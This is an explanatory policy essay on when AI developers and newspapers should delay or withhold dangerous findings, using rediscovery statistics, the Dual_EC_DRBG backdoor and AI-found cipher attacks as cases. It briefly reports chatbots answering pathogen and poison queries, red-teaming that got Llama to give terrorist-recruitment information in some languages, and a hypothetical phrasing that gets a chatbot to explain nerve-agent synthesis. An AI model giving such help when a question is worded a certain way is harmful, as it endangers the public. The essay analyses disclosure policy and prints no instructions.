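OpenAI had banned the users without telling the police, and US law did not require it to tell them. According to The Decoder, employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5 came out, and executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. The company reportedly lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. The original high rating was public, since OpenAI had announced at release that it was treating the model's reasoning version as high-risk in biology as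 a precaution. The *Journal* added evidence of how the safeguards had performed with real users, which a test before release could not provide.

OpenAI told the newspaper most of the queries concerned poisons. It said its protections had become "significantly stronger" and that it tests every model before release. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company reports conversations to law enforcement when it identifies an imminent and credible risk. IBTimes UK also says users sent similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. Herald Business says most chatbots were similarly vulnerable, but neither outlet gives figures to compare them.

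The accounts of the investigation name the products and describe the questions, but don't repeat the instructions. They also leave out how OpenAI detected the users, which Pearl says the *Journal* never fully explained. The newspaper may have been protecting the company's methods, or it may not have known them. Omitting the instructions is easier to justify, because legislators don't need them to decide whether companies should report such users to the police.

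Without the answers, however, readers have to rely on unnamed people's accounts of what the experts thought, and can't tell how much ChatGPT added to what was already in books. Pearl argues that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given attackers so far has been general advice and encouragement, and The Decoder considers it an open question whether they add risk. An editor could give readers better evidence without printing dangerous instructions, for example by having named specialists compare the answers with published sources and report only their conclusions.

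Sources sometimes withhold dangerous material from newspapers themselves. In April 2026 the *Times* reported that chatbots had given scientists information about biological weapons. Dance wrote in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that the MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt shared several exchanges but considered others too dangerous to share. Another of the scientists, David Relman, had opposed publishing Fouchier's flu paper in 2012. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

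### No confirmed request over an AI story

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a government or an AI developer asking a newspaper or broadcaster to delay, cut or drop a story about dangerous AI capabilities. Accounts of the *Journal*'s investigation mention no such request from OpenAI, although the company knew enough about the story to comment on it. Faisal's summary of the December reports on encryption describes the NSA's request to two companies but no request to an editor.

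The December reports left out which encryption the unpublished discoveries affected. The reporters may not have known, their sources may have refused to say, or editors may have removed the detail after a request. Readers can't tell from the articles which explanation is correct.

The lack of a documented request is weak evidence that nobody has made one. Readers learned of the White House's request over the wiretapping story only when the *Times* disclosed it, after publishing nothing about the program for a year. If an editor were holding an AI story now, the public would probably not know.

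Developers could also pressure newspapers in ways that an intelligence agency usually can't. They decide which reporters get interviews and early access to models, and some pay publishers to use their articles. The *Journal*'s owner, News Corp, signed such an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and the newspaper still published its investigation.

A developer may have a good reason to ask for a short delay. Suppose a reporter learns that phrasing a question a certain way gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the developer asks for three days to block that phrasing. The editor can agree to publish on the fourth day, have a specialist check whether the phrasing still works, and leave it out of the article. If the developer also asks the newspaper not to name the chatbot, the editor has much less reason to agree, because the developer's customers need to know which product failed.

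## Whether delay reduces harm

A delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time, the finding stays secret, and nobody else discovers it first. Holding a story for three days, for example, makes sense if the developer can block the dangerous phrasing in that time. The Paypers reported that the three US offices behind the December 2026 joint statement on encryption gave the usual reason for delay, which was to harden and modernise networks before AI systems that can attack ciphers became widespread.

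### Attackers and defenders

Publishing a finding helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to guard against it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe what determines which group gains more. Attackers gain most if they are in the paper's "Goldilocks zone", where they have the skill to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. A foreign intelligence agency may find a flaw without help, and an amateur may not understand a paper about it. If the paper comes with working code, the amateur gains too.

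Publishing a finding helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, a repair exists, and they can get the repair to everyone who needs it. Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway, so publication helps them less.

Biological threats are harder to defend against. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and if scientists cannot make one for a new virus either, a paper on how to produce that virus mainly helps attackers. Some physical systems are also hard to protect. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

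Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws. Nobody can patch the social habits that AI can exploit, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

Shevlane and Dafoe were arguing against researchers who wanted more openness after OpenAI held back its GPT-2 text generator in 2019. The team that built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, released it on the grounds that criminals could easily build their own and defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that many wrongdoers have less talent and computing power than a state, and that rebuilding a published result is easier than having the original idea. They also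 said that researchers shouldn't excuse publishing on the grounds that someone else soon will, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for researchers who might follow the same rule, but it doesn't stop criminals from misusing a model they have already downloaded.

The framework leaves out other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, as its authors acknowledge. Its contrast between software and biology has also weakened since 2020, and whether a quick repair exists matters more than the field. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, while DNA companies were able to update their screening software before Microsoft's protein paper came out.

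Organisations can usually replace a broken cipher, but doing so takes a long time, as the retirement of RC4 showed. NIST has already standardised post-quantum replacements for today's vulnerable ciphers, but organisations still have to do most of the work of installing them.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two American studies from 2017 measured how often software flaws are rediscovered and got quite different rates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, covers more than 200 zero-day flaws, which attackers can use before the software's maker knows about them. The share that others independently discovered and disclosed was 5.76 percent over a year and under 1 percent over 90 days.

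The zero-day flaws described in Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. The Intercept (2017) reported that neither a flaw's severity nor how widely people used the program predicted how long the flaw lasted. An official who asks for silence therefore can't know how long a particular flaw will stay hidden.

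Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to the software's makers. Their first version, in July, put the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year, based on more than 4,300 flaws, as Naked Security reported. After reviewers commented, they rechecked their data and found that many of the duplicates for Google's Chrome browser came from a single source, often Google's own testing software. The October revision covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and finds that 12.7 percent had a second discoverer. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and only 3.5 percent for the encryption library OpenSSL. OpenSSL's records are incomplete, however. For example, they list only one of the two teams that found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had been in the code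 for years.

The two studies measured different things. RAND studied a private collection of flaws that people had already turned into working attacks, and counted a rediscovery only when a flaw became public. Herr and colleagues could count duplicate reports only until the maker released a patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Criminals rarely report flaws, so the true rate of rediscovery is probably higher. Other errors inflate the estimate, because researchers follow one another's work and a few submit the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards.

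If the chance of rediscovery is a constant p each year, the chance over a delay of t years is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. At 15 percent a year, a round figure slightly above the revised average, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 percent.

Both studies predate today's AI models. In 2026, separate groups found the same PHP and Linux flaws, which suggests that rediscovery can now be fast but doesn't provide a rate. The last row of the table therefore assumes that rivals have a 50% chance of finding the result in any four-month period. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the best models anyone can download were only months behind the leading closed ones, which makes such a rate plausible. But the lag between models doesn't measure how quickly rivals rediscover a result, because a rival with an equally good model may never search in the right place.

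| Chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% a year (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.5% | 16% | 26% |
| 15% a year | 1.3% | 4% | 39% | 56% |
| 50% every four months (assumed) | 16% | 40% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The risk in the first few weeks may be higher than these figures suggest. For Chrome, 6.9 percent of the flaws had a second report within a month, while a constant rate of 10.8 percent a year would give about 1 percent. Chrome's public bug tracker may have raised the early rate by drawing attention to similar flaws.

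Even on the fastest assumption, a finding will usually stay secret for the 30 days a vendor needs to write a patch, but it almost certainly won't for the three years banks need to replace a cipher. At the older rates, it has a better than even chance of staying secret that long, but a failure would do serious harm because attackers would find most banks unprepared. Banks need to start the replacement immediately, so someone has to tell them what to replace.

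People have used the two studies to support opposite policies. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare, a government board would seldom vote to disclose flaws the NSA holds. Herr told CyberScoop that a high rediscovery rate meant governments should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each one more strictly. Ablon favoured stockpiling when adversaries don't know of a flaw, because disclosure would let them repair their own systems. Stockpiling in that case helps an agency that wants to exploit the flaw, but it doesn't protect the country's own citizens who use the same software.

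### Leaks and vague warnings

Secrets also get out through theft and gossip. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, hackers have recently broken into AI companies, so code-breaking methods stored there may be vulnerable to theft. The NSA itself lost its EternalBlue tool to thieves. Showing a finding to more people adds to the risk. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its lattice results to several cryptographers in November 2026, and that *Nature* published an article on November 26 speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Word of a result had got out, but the method apparently stayed secret until Anthropic published it four days later.

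Rivals can benefit from learning only that a weakness exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group could set its AI to attack any of ten widely used ciphers and thinks it has a 2 percent chance of breaking each. It may decide the computing time isn't worth the money. Then an intelligence agency announces that AI has found a weakness in a cipher in current use. If the group assumes that exactly one of the ten is weak, the chance for each cipher averages 10 percent. An assurance that one of them is safe raises the average for the other nine to 11 percent.

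Similarly, in December, anonymous sources ruled out RSA-2048, and experts quoted in Hindustan Times linked the NSA's warning to elliptic curve cryptography with 256-bit keys. The software developer Filippo Valsorda called the NSA's statement "not business as usual", and foreign intelligence agencies can notice that as easily as he can.

Speculation can also send attackers in the wrong direction. In late November the cryptocurrency company Coinbase wrote that the rumours centred on a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) found no evidence of such a breakthrough. Still, a warning that names no system leaves defenders worse off than attackers. The criminals in the example can try one cipher at a time, while a bank that takes the warning seriously has to consider replacing all ten.

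### What silence costs

Delay harms users first. An organisation has to know which cipher is weak and how long its data must stay secret before it can prioritise replacements. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27 percent of companies were set to take the necessary precautions against quantum computers in time. Staff at the rest may struggle to persuade their managers to pay for an upgrade if nobody will tell them which cipher is weak.

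Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, wrote before the warnings that uncertainty about what AI could do to common ciphers "does real damage". He worried that organisations might abandon sound ciphers, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Publication can settle such questions quickly. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic described a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, and HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. Publishing that attack was an easy choice because HAWK was still experimental.

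Withheld findings can also be wrong. In the same July report, Anthropic said Claude had taken about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident the method was correct. If such a result stays inside a company or agency, only the people it chooses can look for mistakes. Herr and colleagues corrected their rediscovery rate because outsiders had read the first version, but outsiders could not recheck RAND's private data in the same way.

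Secrecy can also hide embarrassing findings. The red-teaming study that NIST left unpublished found that Meta's Llama would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati and some other languages. If NIST had published the study, organisations using Llama could have tested for that weakness. The Decoder reports that a former NIST employee compared the difficulty of publishing such work, even under President Biden, to past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.

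### Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA's assurances

Cryptographers have a specific reason to doubt the NSA when it asks them to trust something they can't check. Computers make secret keys from random numbers. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had helped develop.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is thought to be practically impossible. To produce a random number, the generator multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result's horizontal coordinate. It then multiplies P by s and uses the horizontal coordinate of that result as the next secret number.

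The standard did not explain where Q came from. Whoever chose it could have picked a number d and arranged the points so that P = d × Q. That person could take the output point, s × Q, and multiply it by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore every later output, including keys. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

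In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a backdoor, but they could not show that anyone had d, the secret number needed to use it. The Snowden documents in 2013 referred to the NSA deliberately placing a backdoor in an algorithm, according to *Mathematician warns US spies may be weakening next-gen encryption*, a *New Scientist* article copied on Jimmys Post. NIST dropped the generator the following year. The NSA has never confirmed that it had d.

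Others exploited the same design in Juniper's network equipment. The equipment used the generator with the company's own Q, which intruders replaced with theirs in 2012. Juniper announced the intrusion three years later. The cryptographer Bart Preneel cites Juniper as an example of the risks of building in access for eavesdroppers.

The distrust has lasted. In 2022 the NSA's cybersecurity director promised that the coming post-quantum standards would contain no backdoors. TechNewsWorld's *NSA's Claim Backdoor Off Encryption Table Draws Skepticism from Cyber Pros* reported that the promise "induced a few smirks" among security professionals. The next year the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein accused NIST of obscuring the NSA's role in those standards and of overstating the strength of one version of Kyber by multiplying two numbers it should have added. NIST denied weakening anything and called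 the calculation a matter of scientific uncertainty. Kyber became ML-KEM, one of the standards the NSA told people to adopt in December 2026.

An earlier episode is more favourable to the agency. In the 1970s IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for government and banks, discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new attack that compares how small changes in a message affect the encrypted result. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Outsiders suspected that the unexplained design choices hid a backdoor. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, and the cipher turned out to resist it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, gave the full explanation in 1994.

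That secret lasted about 16 years and concealed a real improvement. Meanwhile, designers who did not know of the attack produced ciphers that it could break, including Japan's FEAL. In both cases, outsiders had seen a design that an agency would not explain.

### Conditions for a defensible request

A developer could limit these harms by setting conditions before it agrees to stay silent, for example if the NSA asks it not to publish a practical attack that its model has found on a cipher banks use to approve payments.

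The agency should name the harm it wants to prevent, for example that thieves could forge payments until the banks change their software. A phrase such as "damage to national security" could cover embarrassment as well as danger, and nobody could test whether withholding the finding would help. The agency should also ask to withhold only what is necessary to prevent the harm. In this example, that probably means holding back the method and the code while telling the banks which cipher to replace and how urgently.

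The request needs an end date because the risk of rediscovery grows with time, and because defenders put off work that has no deadline. The date should depend on how long the repair takes. Thirty days may be enough for a patch. If banks need three years to replace the cipher, the flaw probably won't stay secret that long, so the developer could give them a few months to work on the most exposed systems and then publish. To extend the delay, the agency should have to show what the banks have repaired so far. The delay should end early if attackers start using the flaw, as it already does under the usual disclosure deadlines for software.

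Independent reviewers should check both the attack and the claim that withholding it will help. This guards against mistakes and against an agency that wants to use the flaw itself. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which examined Anthropic's lattice papers, offers on its website to advise on "how to disclose a break". But according to Mediasat, the group had not said at its launch how it would choose cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Its members participate in a personal capacity, and several have ties to companies with an interest in cryptography. To review a request like this one, the group would need rules on conflicts of interest and a promise to publish its conclusions once the delay ends.

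If the developer and the agency disagree, someone other than the agency should decide. The voluntary scheme of 1981 had an appeal committee for this purpose. The researchers who made the finding should be able to appeal too, since their managers may give in to protect the company's relations with the government.

Finally, the developer should disclose afterwards that the agency made the request. Outsiders could then count such requests and compare the predicted harm with what happened. The developer could prove it had not rewritten the agency's reasons by posting a hash of the request on the day it agrees and publishing the text later, much as Anthropic does with software flaws.

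A request to stop research is harder to justify on these terms, because there is no finding to review and nobody can say which users need protection. The agency could still give a reason and an end date, and the company could still disclose the request later.

### Objections from both sides

Security officials could object that some of these conditions would reveal the secret. Naming the harm may identify the target, any outside reviewer might leak it, and publishing the hash of a request would alert rivals that something exists. Officials could reduce the first two risks by briefing a few reviewers with security clearances, but the government decides who gets a clearance, so the reviewers would be less independent. Instead of publishing the hash, the developer could leave it with a neutral third party until the end date. However, if the agency's real purpose is to keep a foreign army using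 a weak cipher, no end date will suit it, and the developer should at least know that it is being asked to support that purpose.

Supporters of openness could object that conditions make suppression look respectable. An agency might make requests more often if it could send a form instead of making an awkward telephone call, and companies might agree to each one because the procedure seems fair. Arrangements for sharing the details with selected experts may also fail, as the one planned for the H5N1 papers did. Peikert wants AI companies to be more open by giving academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and by publishing failed attacks. This would allow more people to check the ciphers, but also to break them.

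Knodel, who favours careful disclosure, wrote that it would have been better if everyone had waited patiently for the lattice papers. It is easier to wait patiently when you know how long the wait will be. A developer can help by announcing its normal publication deadline before it has a dangerous finding, so that an official who wants the finding withheld for longer has to ask for an exception.
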